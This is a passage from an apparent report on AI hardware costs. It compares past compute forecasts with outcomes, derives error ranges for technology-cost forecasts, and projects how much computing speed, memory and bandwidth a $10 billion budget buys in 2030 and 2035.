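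The optical example was a chiplet (a small add-on chip) from Ayar Labs that carries 2 terabits per second over up to 2 km. Chips did get much faster links, but over copper. Rubin's NVLink carries 12 terabits per second in each direction, as much as six of those chiplets. Nvidia lowered that specification from 14.4 terabits per second in October 2026. As of late 2026, co-packaged optics is on sale only in switches.

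Veedrac correctly predicted that memory would hold back growth sooner than transistor density would. A reader suggested that within ten years or so hardware would make up less than a tenth of the cost of training, with most of the rest going to electricity, upkeep and rent. Veedrac doubted, also correctly, that energy costs would dominate to that extent this decade. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data center, electricity is 7 percent of the yearly cost.

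### A count of H100s from 2023

A hardware engineer asked the same question in 2023 in a short report on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years*, and estimated that $10 billion would pay for 100,000 to 200,000 H100s. The estimate drew on two prices. An eight-GPU server cost $400,000 to $500,000, so $10 billion would buy 160,000 to 200,000 GPUs. Amazon rented out H100s at about $5 an hour on a three-year commitment. Three years of rent comes to $131,000 per GPU, so $10 billion would cover only 76,000 GPUs. The low end of the estimate fits a rental of about two years.

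The earlier estimate can be compared with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Tennessee that Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a year later, in September 2024. Musk said xAI built it in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). TechRadar put its cost at $3–4 billion. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) put the cost of the servers alone at more than $4 billion for clusters of this size in general. SemiAnalysis later estimated that a large cloud company pays about $250,000 per server, including storage and network, or $3.1 billion for 100,000 GPUs.

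At $3.1 to $4 billion per 100,000 GPUs, $10 billion would have bought 250,000 to 320,000, well above the forecast. But these figures leave out the building, cooling and power supply. At the $2.1 billion from the chapter on pricing, the total rises to $5.2–6.1 billion, and $10 billion buys 160,000 to 190,000. This is inside the 2023 range, because the engineer's server price was too high by about as much as the missing building would have cost. (xAI saved some of that cost by converting an old factory.)

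Spending in 2024 gives a rougher check on the earlier estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk spent roughly $10 billion on AI training hardware in 2024* (2024) estimates that xAI and Tesla together announced well over $10 billion of spending on AI hardware that year. xAI's Colossus cluster was to grow to 200,000 GPUs within months, but the spending total also covers Tesla's own machines, so dividing it by that GPU count wouldn't give a price per GPU.

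The engineer also forecast that the hardware could perform a training run of 10²⁷ operations, with a 90 percent range of 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷. He or she assumed that the chips would reach only 20 percent of their peak speed, because nobody had run so many together. Patel and Nishball reported that large training runs reached 35 percent of peak speed at 8 bits and 40 percent at 16 bits. At those rates, 178,000 H100s running for a year would perform 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ operations, so the central forecast was low by a factor of two to four.

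No company has used a $10 billion hardware purchase for a single training run. The closest case with published figures is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That amount of chip time works out to 3.5 to 6 × 10²⁶ operations, just inside the range, for about a twentieth of the $10 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the $490 million covers only the time the chips spent on Grok 4, and their owner can use them again.

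### Cotra's 2.5-year doubling

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies would be able to afford the computing needed for AI that transforms the economy. One input was the number of operations a dollar buys. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that this number would double every 2.5 years and level off after growing a millionfold by 2100. That doubling time is equivalent to growth of 32 percent a year, which matches the rate for complete supercomputers in the chapter on trends. It is also very close to the doubling time of 2.46 years in *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

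The level can be checked against Grok 4. Cotra's model has a dollar buying 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, counting only the third of peak speed that she expected chips to reach. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out to about $2 per H100-hour, so on the same basis a dollar bought

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × ⅓ ÷ $2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

Cotra's figure is in 2020 dollars. Adjusted for the rise of about a quarter in consumer prices since then, the real value is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷, so the forecast was too low by a factor of nearly two after five years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also describes Cotra's estimates of hardware prices and spending as close. It attributes most of the error in her overall forecast to software, where she expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year and the actual figure was about 200 percent.

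The good result for hardware was partly luck. Hadshar's comparison, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes three corrections Cotra made in 2022. Cotra had used the V100, which was about to be replaced by a chip two to three times as powerful per dollar. She had used a public rental price, although large companies pay a half to a third of that. And developers had learned to use about half of peak speed instead of a third. If these corrections are independent, they raise the 2020 starting level by a factor of 6 to 14. If that level then grew by 32 percent a year, it would reach 2.4–5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar in 2025. Even GB200 racks, which offer about 1.5 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as H100s by SemiAnalysis's prices, reached only about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. So with the right starting price, the same growth rate would have been too optimistic for 16-bit arithmetic.

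Cotra had warned about this part of her work. She called the hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not consulted the industry's own technical reports. She also listed where a 144-fold gain over about 20 years might come from:

3 (transistors) × 6 (chips designed for AI) × 2 × 2 × 2 (cheaper production and sale) = 144

This is growth of 28 percent a year, slightly less than the rate she used. The technical gains have come early. Transistor density has risen 3.2-fold since 2020, although wafers have become more expensive. Rubin runs more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The three factors of two depend on chip designs stabilizing, which would let designers spread their research costs over more years and charge less. That has not begun, since Nvidia's gross margin is near 75 percent.

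Later forecasters did worse on the same question. In a 2022 tournament organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants predicted the lowest price of computing speed in 2024. One team commented that most forecasters started from an outdated Wikipedia table and so predicted 2024 prices higher than those already available.

### Sorting the errors

None of these estimates is specifically for 2026, but applying Cotra's growth rate to 2024 prices shows how far off a forecast can be when it misses a shortage. By the figures in the chapter on pricing, $10 billion bought 3.6–4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits in GB200 racks, the leading system of 2024. At Cotra's rate of 32 percent a year, that should have risen to 6.3–7.7 × 10²⁰ by 2026. The 2026 baseline is 2.4 × 10²⁰, about a third as much.

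Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's higher prices and its preference for short number formats. At 8 bits, the forecast would have been too high by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. Memory prices explain less of the gap. At mid-2026 prices, memory and storage account for about $2.4 million of the $12 million cost of an installed Rubin rack, so the budget would have bought only 1.25 times as much if they had been free.

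The table separates the errors by cause and gives the size of each on its own.

| Error | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price layer | Veedrac priced a finished machine at roughly the cost of its parts | 20× too much hardware |
| Outdated starting price | Cotra used the public rental price of an old chip | 6–14× too little computing |
| Technology that didn't arrive | NRAM in place of DRAM, per wafer of processors | 10× too much memory |
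| Unit slip | Terabits labeled as terabytes | 8× too much memory |
| Wrong trend | A roadmap's transistor density for 2028 | about 4× too dense |
| Missed shortage | Memory and storage prices in 2026 | at most 1.25× too much hardware |

Errors within an estimate can multiply. Veedrac's 100,000 machines with 240 terabytes each would have had 24 million terabytes of memory, about 1,400 times the HBM in the 2026 baseline. Errors can also cancel, as they did in the 2023 estimate and in Cotra's, so a correct total is weak evidence that the inputs were right.

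The two largest errors are in the starting price, which a forecaster can check on the day of the forecast by applying the method to a system that somebody has just bought. Veedrac's method would have failed this test in 2021. It gave a price of $100,000 for equipment containing $20,000 of silicon, while a Cerebras machine was on sale for far more.

### An error range from past forecasts

The growth rate may change even if the starting price is right. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research criticized Cotra's model for treating the halving time of computing prices as a single fixed number, which made its results look too certain. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a method for calculating a range instead.

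They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + μ + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

Each year the cost changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation σ. In this random walk, a shock shifts the cost permanently, and the next year's change starts from the new level. The trend line from the earlier chapter instead assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

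The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. The result can be wrong in two ways:

- New shocks accumulate. Over τ years their variances add up to σ²τ.
- The estimated drift is itself an average of *m* random changes, so its variance is σ²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/*m*.

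The two parts are independent, so the variance of the forecast error is

variance = σ² (τ + τ²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. For each possible year, they used only earlier data to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the results, more than 6,000 forecasts in all, with what happened. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the forecast variance would roughly correct for this.

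The formula also needs a value for σ. Farmer and Lafond found 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. They also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more. Their fitted line gives σ = 0.23 for something that improves by 32 percent a year, so the transistor value is a reasonable choice for AI hardware. With 18 years of data, the length of Del Sozzo and colleagues' series, a forecast four years ahead has a variance of

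2 × 0.24² × (4 + 16/18) ≈ 0.56

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.75. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, and e<sup>1.645 × 0.75</sup> ≈ 3.4, so the range runs from the forecast divided by 3.4 to the forecast multiplied by 3.4. The table gives this factor for other cases.

| Forecast from 2026 for | 3 years of data, σ = 0.24 | 18 years of data, σ = 0.24 | 18 years of data, σ = 0.38 (DRAM) |
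|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2030 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 2035 | 29 | 7.8 | 26 |

The formula also helps to distinguish bad luck from a mistake. Cotra forecast five years ahead and missed by a factor of nearly two. With about ten years of data, one standard deviation for such a forecast is a factor of 2.5, so her miss was within the normal range. Veedrac missed by a factor of 20, which is about five standard deviations for a forecast three years ahead with 50 years of data, and too large for ordinary fluctuations around a trend to explain.

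### Why three years of data support only a short forecast

The two parts of the variance are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of years of data, *m*. With three years of data, uncertainty about the trend is therefore the larger part for any forecast more than three years ahead, and it grows with the square of the horizon. Having 3 years of data rather than 18 makes little difference to a forecast for 2027, but it raises the factor for 2035 from 7.8 to 29.

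Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year for AI chips is based on three years, 2023 to 2025. Its interval of 36 to 66 percent gives a 2030 range of about 1.5 times higher or lower, compared with 5.5 times in the table. The interval doesn't account for future shocks or the chance that those three years were unusual.

Using quarterly instead of annual data doesn't improve the estimate of the drift. The intermediate values cancel out when the changes are averaged, so the estimate depends only on the first and last of the 12 quarterly figures. More frequent data can improve the estimate of σ, but only if the quarters are independent, and here one change of product generation dominates the series.

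The table also understates the uncertainty in the three-year case because it uses the σ for transistors. A forecaster who estimates σ from the same short series has to multiply the variance by (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of years of data. This factor is 1.13 for 18 years and 3 for four years. For three years, the formula divides by zero and gives no finite variance.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. A forecaster who uses a longer history for AI chips first has to remove one-time gains, such as those from tensor cores, as in the chapter on trends. Adding a learning curve, which forecasts from cumulative production, won't narrow the range much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that such forecasts usually miss in the same direction as forecasts based on time,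 and by similar amounts.

For memory, even the wide range in the last column of the table may be too narrow. TrendForce puts the rise in server DRAM prices in 2026 at about 270 percent, which is 1.31 on the logarithmic scale. With σ = 0.38, that is 3.4 standard deviations above no change, and even further above the long decline in DRAM prices in the data. If the shocks followed a normal distribution, a rise that large would happen about once in 3,000 years. DRAM prices have swung sharply several times since the 1990s, so a buyer who needs a lot of memory should plan for a shortage as a separate case instead of relying on the formula to cover it.

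## A worked projection for 2030 and 2035

If the component trends from the earlier chapters continue, $10 billion in 2026 dollars will buy about 1.65 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8 bits in 2030, 1.6 times as much as in 2026. A memory shortage that lasts until 2030 would lower the figure to 1.4 × 10²¹. Cheaper memory and lower margins would raise it to 2.1 × 10²¹, even with the added cost of optical links. All three results are well below the top-down projection of 3.2 × 10²¹.

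### The cost of one petaFLOP/s

The calculation is easiest with a fixed unit of system. The unit here is one PFLOP/s of dense 8-bit speed, together with the memory, links and power that a Rubin system has for each PFLOP/s. If the unit contains a quantity *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of part *i* at price *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, its cost *C* and the capacity *F* that a budget *B* buys are

*C* = Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

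*F* = *B* ÷ *C*

The table divides the 2026 all-in cost of $167,000 per GPU by the GPU's 17.5 PFLOP/s.

| Part, 2026 | Quantity per PFLOP/s | Price | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU package without HBM | 0.057 | $55,000 | $3,143 | 33.0% |
| HBM | 16.5 GB | $16.40 per GB | $270 | 2.8% |
| CPU memory | 42.9 GB | $14.80 per GB | $635 | 6.7% |
| Storage | one GPU's share × 0.057 | $17,800 | $1,016 | 10.7% |
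| Links | 0.171 TB/s scale-up, 0.026 TB/s scale-out | $5,880 per TB/s of scale-up | $1,008 | 10.6% |
| Other rack parts | one GPU's share × 0.057 | $11,800 | $675 | 7.1% |
| Site | 0.185 kW | $15,000 per kW | $2,778 | 29.2% |
| Total | | | $9,525 | |

Memory bandwidth (1.1 TB/s per unit) has no row because it comes with the HBM. The price of the links covers both networks, since Bernstein gives a single figure for them. At $9,525 per unit, $10 billion buys 1.05 million PFLOP/s, the baseline from the chapter on pricing.

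An existing site gives a rough check on this model's costs. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle cost $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. An H100 provides about 1 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, which costs $41,700 in the model.

HBM makes up less than 3 percent of this total, compared with 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips. The shares differ because Epoch AI's component estimate leaves out racks, networks, cooling, buildings and Nvidia's margin.

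### What a price change does to capacity

If the price of part *i* rises by a fraction *x* and the part has a share *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of the total cost, the unit cost rises by a factor of 1 + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*. Capacity therefore changes by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*) ≈ 1 − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*x* for small *x*

A 1 percent rise in the price of the site adds $28 to the cost of each unit and lowers capacity by 0.29 percent. Doubling the site price lowers capacity by 23 percent, rather than the 29 percent that scaling up this rate would give, because the buyer spreads the extra cost over fewer units.

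A 1 percent rise in the price of HBM lowers capacity by 0.03 percent if Nvidia passes on the increase without a markup. If Nvidia applies its 75 percent margin, the buyer pays four times the increase, and capacity falls by 0.11 percent.

Chip speed affects capacity more than any price does. If a package does 1 percent more arithmetic for the same money and the rest of the system is unchanged, capacity rises by 1 percent. If the buyer also expands memory, storage and links to keep pace, the gain is about 0.7 percent, because only the package, the other rack parts and the site become cheaper per PFLOP/s.

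### Inputs for three scenarios

In the Trend scenario, each component follows the path described in its chapter. The Scarcity scenario is the same except that memory stays scarce until 2030. In the Relief scenario, memory prices return to normal, Nvidia's gross margin falls to 50 percent, and co-packaged optics reaches the scale-up network on schedule.

All three keep the 2026 quantities of memory, storage and links per PFLOP/s. Past chips support this choice at 16-bit precision, where HBM per PFLOP/s has hardly changed since the H100 and scale-up bandwidth per PFLOP/s has fallen only from 0.9 to 0.75 TB/s. Prices are in 2026 dollars.

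| Input | 2026 | Trend 2030 | Scarcity 2030 | Relief 2030 | Trend 2035 | Relief 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed per package (PFLOP/s) | 17.5 | 29.75 | 29.75 | 29.75 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Package without HBM | $55,000 | $59,000 | $59,000 | $29,400 | $59,000 | $29,400 |
| HBM per GB | $16.40 | $12 | $28 | $8 | $5.40 | $5.40 |
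| CPU memory per GB | $14.80 | $11.10 | $17.80 | $4.40 | $3.10 | $3.10 |
| Storage per PFLOP/s | $1,016 | $762 | $1,219 | $305 | $213 | $213 |
| Links per TB/s of scale-up | $5,880 | $3,480 | $3,480 | $5,960 | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| Other rack parts per package | $11,800 | $11,800 | $11,800 | $11,800 | $11,800 | $11,800 |
| Site power per package (kW) | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.48 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Site price per kW | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
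| Memory bandwidth per package (TB/s) | 19.2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 84 | 84 |
| Cost per PFLOP/s | $9,525 | $6,050 | $7,050 | $4,790 | $3,490 | $2,900 |

The speed per package in 2030 is 1.7 times Rubin's, the middle of the range that TSMC's announced nodes allow. The package costs slightly more because its dies cost more. To keep the unit's ratio of memory to speed, the package needs 490 GB of HBM, or 61 GB in each of eight stacks, just under the HBM4 standard's limit of 64 GB. The memory bandwidth follows the Korean roadmap, in which a stack reaches 8 TB/s in 2031.

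HBM prices for 2030 come from the chapter on memory. Less is known about CPU memory and storage. Their prices fall by a quarter in Trend, much like HBM's, and rise by a fifth in Scarcity. In Relief they fall by 70 percent, which still leaves CPU memory above the $3 per gigabyte that ordinary DRAM cost in 2024.

In the projection, link prices fall 14 percent a year, the rate at which scale-up bandwidth per dollar has grown. The Relief scenario adds optics at $0.31 per Gb/s, today's cost of the parts alone. Suppliers could earn a 50 percent margin at that price only if their costs fell by half.

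### The assumptions in order of importance

Changing one input of the Trend scenario at a time shows how much each assumption matters in 2030.

| Assumption | Change from Trend | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per transistor | Double again, as with Rubin | +50% |
| Memory and storage prices | Scarcity or Relief values | −14% to +15% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 50% instead of 75% | +20% |
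| Speed per package | 1.5 or 1.9 times Rubin's | −8% to +8% |
| Site power per GPU | 3.9 or 2.5 kW | −5% to +7% |
| Scale-up network | Optics instead of copper | −8% |
| Wafer price | $45,000 or $30,000 | −1% to +1% |

The first entry matters most, but no roadmap covers it, and Nvidia may not be able to repeat Rubin's gain. Wafer prices, which analysts dispute at length, rank last.

If Nvidia charges its usual margin on the additional HBM cost, the loss from scarce memory grows from 14 to 21 percent, and memory becomes the largest risk in the table.

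### Results for 2030

| $10 billion, all-in | 2026 | Trend | Scarcity | Relief | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 1.05 | 1.65 | 1.42 | 2.09 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Speed at 16 bits (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.8–5.1 |
| HBM capacity (PB) | 17 | 27 | 23 | 34 | 20–37 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 1,150 | 2,800 | 2,400 | 3,500 | 1,500–4,300 |
| Scale-up bandwidth (PB/s) | 180 | 280 | 240 | 360 | 210–380 |
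| Scale-out bandwidth (PB/s) | 27 | 43 | 36 | 54 | 32–58 |

The low end of the range combines Scarcity with the slowest chip and a full Nvidia margin on the additional HBM cost. The high end combines Relief with the fastest chip. For memory bandwidth, the range also includes stacks of 4 to 8 TB/s, in case chips fall short of the roadmap.

These ranges cover only the inputs that the scenarios vary, and past forecasting errors are much larger. The formula from the previous chapter gives a factor of 3.4 in each direction for 2030, so the 90 percent range for 8-bit speed runs from about 0.5 to 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

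The number of GPUs hardly changes. In Trend the budget buys about 56,000 packages, compared with 60,000 in 2026, and nearly all of the gain comes from each package doing more.

In Relief, the budget buys 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with optical links. With copper links it would buy 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but in smaller scale-up groups.

### Results for 2035

No published roadmap for logic reaches 2035. TSMC's plans end in 2029, and the Korean memory roadmap describes goals rather than products. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which also projects the supply of AI chips, Shiller (2026) considers it reasonable to extend current trends to 2030 but calls the years after that increasingly murky.

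For 2035 the model therefore extends rates that nobody has committed to. Transistor density reaches 2.5 times Rubin's, which requires stacked transistors to arrive on time. Memory sells at a normal margin, so Scarcity and Trend give the same result. Both scenarios include optics in the scale-up network, because copper would not reach far enough by then.

| $10 billion, all-in, 2035 | Trend and Scarcity | Relief | 90% range around Trend |
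|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.4–22 |
| Speed at 16 bits (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 6.5 | 7.9 | 0.8–51 |
| HBM capacity (PB) | 47 | 57 | 6–370 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 4,800 | 5,800 | 620–38,000 |
| Scale-up bandwidth (PB/s) | 490 | 590 | 63–3,800 |
| Scale-out bandwidth (PB/s) | 74 | 89 | 9–570 |

The range uses the factor of 7.8 from the error formula and spans almost two orders of magnitude. The central figures for 2035 therefore illustrate what steady progress would give, and are too uncertain for a buyer to base contracts on.

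### The first scenario with less memory

If the unit in the Trend scenario had half as much HBM, CPU memory and storage per PFLOP/s, its cost would fall from $6,050 to $5,330, and the budget would buy 1.88 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2030, 14 percent more. Total HBM capacity would fall from 27 to 15 PB, less than the same budget buys today. Each package would have 245 GB of HBM, compared with Rubin's 288 GB.

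Halving only the HBM would raise speed by less than 2 percent. Almost all of the saving comes from CPU memory and storage, which together cost six times as much as the HBM in this scenario. The redesign saves more when memory is expensive. It raises capacity by 21 percent at the Scarcity scenario's prices and by 7 percent at the Relief scenario's.

The added costs can exceed the saving. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, work with long texts and repeatedly return to the same context. According to SemiAnalysis, these long conversations strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move parts of the key-value cache to ordinary DRAM and flash storage.

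Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of such storage by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. They ran 512 coding sessions at a time on one server with eight B300 GPUs, for eight hours in each configuration. With shared flash storage for the cache, the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour as with HBM alone. Without the flash, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated calculations the system had already done. WEKA has an interest in this result, and the test compared flash storage with none rather than with half as much. Still, a buyer who runs agents should cut storage last, even though it is the most expensive kind of memory in the unit.

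### The gap to the top-down projection

With growth of 32 percent a year, the trend for complete supercomputers, the budget would buy 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2030. The Trend scenario gives about half of that, which corresponds to growth of 12 percent a year.

Part of the gap may come from the top-down rate, which is sensitive to rounding. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gives the yearly growth in supercomputer cost as a factor of 2 instead of 1.9. Using 2 lowers growth in speed per dollar to 25 percent a year and the 2030 result to 2.6 × 10²¹.

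The rest comes from improvements that the component model leaves out. Starting from Trend and keeping copper links, they add up as follows:

- Trend: 1.65 × 10²¹ FLOP/s
- with normal memory prices and a 50 percent margin: 2.4 × 10²¹
- with twice as many 8-bit operations per transistor as well: 3.7 × 10²¹

A forecaster who extends the 32 percent trend implicitly assumes cheaper memory, lower margins and most of the gain from another redesign like Rubin's. Cheaper buildings or servers could replace some of these changes, but the model holds their prices constant because no source gives a downward trend for them.

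Recent experience favors the lower figure. At 2026 prices, Rubin provides 20 to 45 percent more 8-bit speed per all-in dollar than the GB200 racks of two years earlier, or 10 to 20 percent a year. But over longer periods there have repeatedly been improvements that no roadmap listed, and a model built from roadmaps cannot include them. A planner who needs a single number for 2030 could take the geometric mean of the two projections, about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. For 2035, the top-down figure is 1.3 × 10²², more than four times the Trend result, and the geometric mean is about 6 × 10²¹.

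### From FLOP/s to useful work

Two systems with the same FLOP/s can serve very different numbers of users. Epoch AI therefore introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. The index is each chip's modeled throughput on a fixed workload, expressed as a multiple of a GB300's.

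Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how such a model works. It uses the roofline model from the first chapter, in which a batch takes as long as the slower of calculating and moving data.

The example is a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each of *n* users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For the whole batch, the calculations take 1.5*n* milliseconds and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5*n* milliseconds. The fixed 869 milliseconds are for reading the weights, which all users share.

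With 400 users, the calculations take 600 milliseconds and moving the data takes 1,069, so doubling the bandwidth would make the rack 1.8 times as fast, while doubling the FLOP/s would not speed it up. Above about 870 users, the calculations take longer than moving the data, and only more FLOP/s would help. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, this happens above 130 users.

Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their peak computing speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low bandwidth figure also covers the time data spends traveling between chips, which this earlier model doesn't treat separately.

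Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents by the new index, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. The larger scale-up group accounts for a factor of 1.9, since the same GPU scores that much higher in a group of 72 than in a group of eight. Memory capacity could explain much of the remaining factor of 13. The weights of Kimi K2.6 fill 500 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the users' caches. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB, which leaves 1,804 GB, 13 times as much. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the index covers other effects too.

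Measurements on real hardware support this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at acceptable speeds. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 was about 20 times as fast as Nvidia's Hopper generation in this test.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines the index with chip sales. This is the source of the growth factors in the chapter on trends, 4.6 a year for the world's capacity to run agents and 2.6 for its 8-bit computing speed. Both factors include the growing number of chips, so neither applies to a fixed budget. Their ratio does, because the number of chips cancels out:

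4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

Each FLOP/s therefore did 1.8 times as much agent work as it had a year earlier, a gain that a forecast stated only in FLOP/s would not have included.

Extending the factor of 1.8 to 2030 would multiply the work per FLOP/s by about ten, which is far too optimistic. Much of the gain came from buyers replacing groups of eight GPUs with groups of 72, and they can make that change only once. In Epoch AI's May model, where every GPU is already in a group of 72, inference capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, no faster than computing speed.

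The result also depends on how fast each user wants an answer. In a November 2026 benchmark that Nexithon Technologies cites, a Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got only 32 per second and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, and the total fell to 804. A manufacturer can report results for the load that makes its product look best. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, gives Nvidia's own measurement that Rubin serves up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. Because that figure is a maximum, it is unsuitable for a budget.

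It is safer to project from the growth of whichever resource limits the work. The table does this for 2030, with the 2026 baseline set to 1.

| Work that $10 billion supports in 2030 | Computing speed is the limit | Memory bandwidth is the limit | HBM capacity is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Trend with half the memory | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Scarcity | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
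| Relief | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

These factors exclude gains from better software. The low-memory design is the best version of Trend for training and short requests, but for agents with long contexts it would support less work per dollar than today's hardware.
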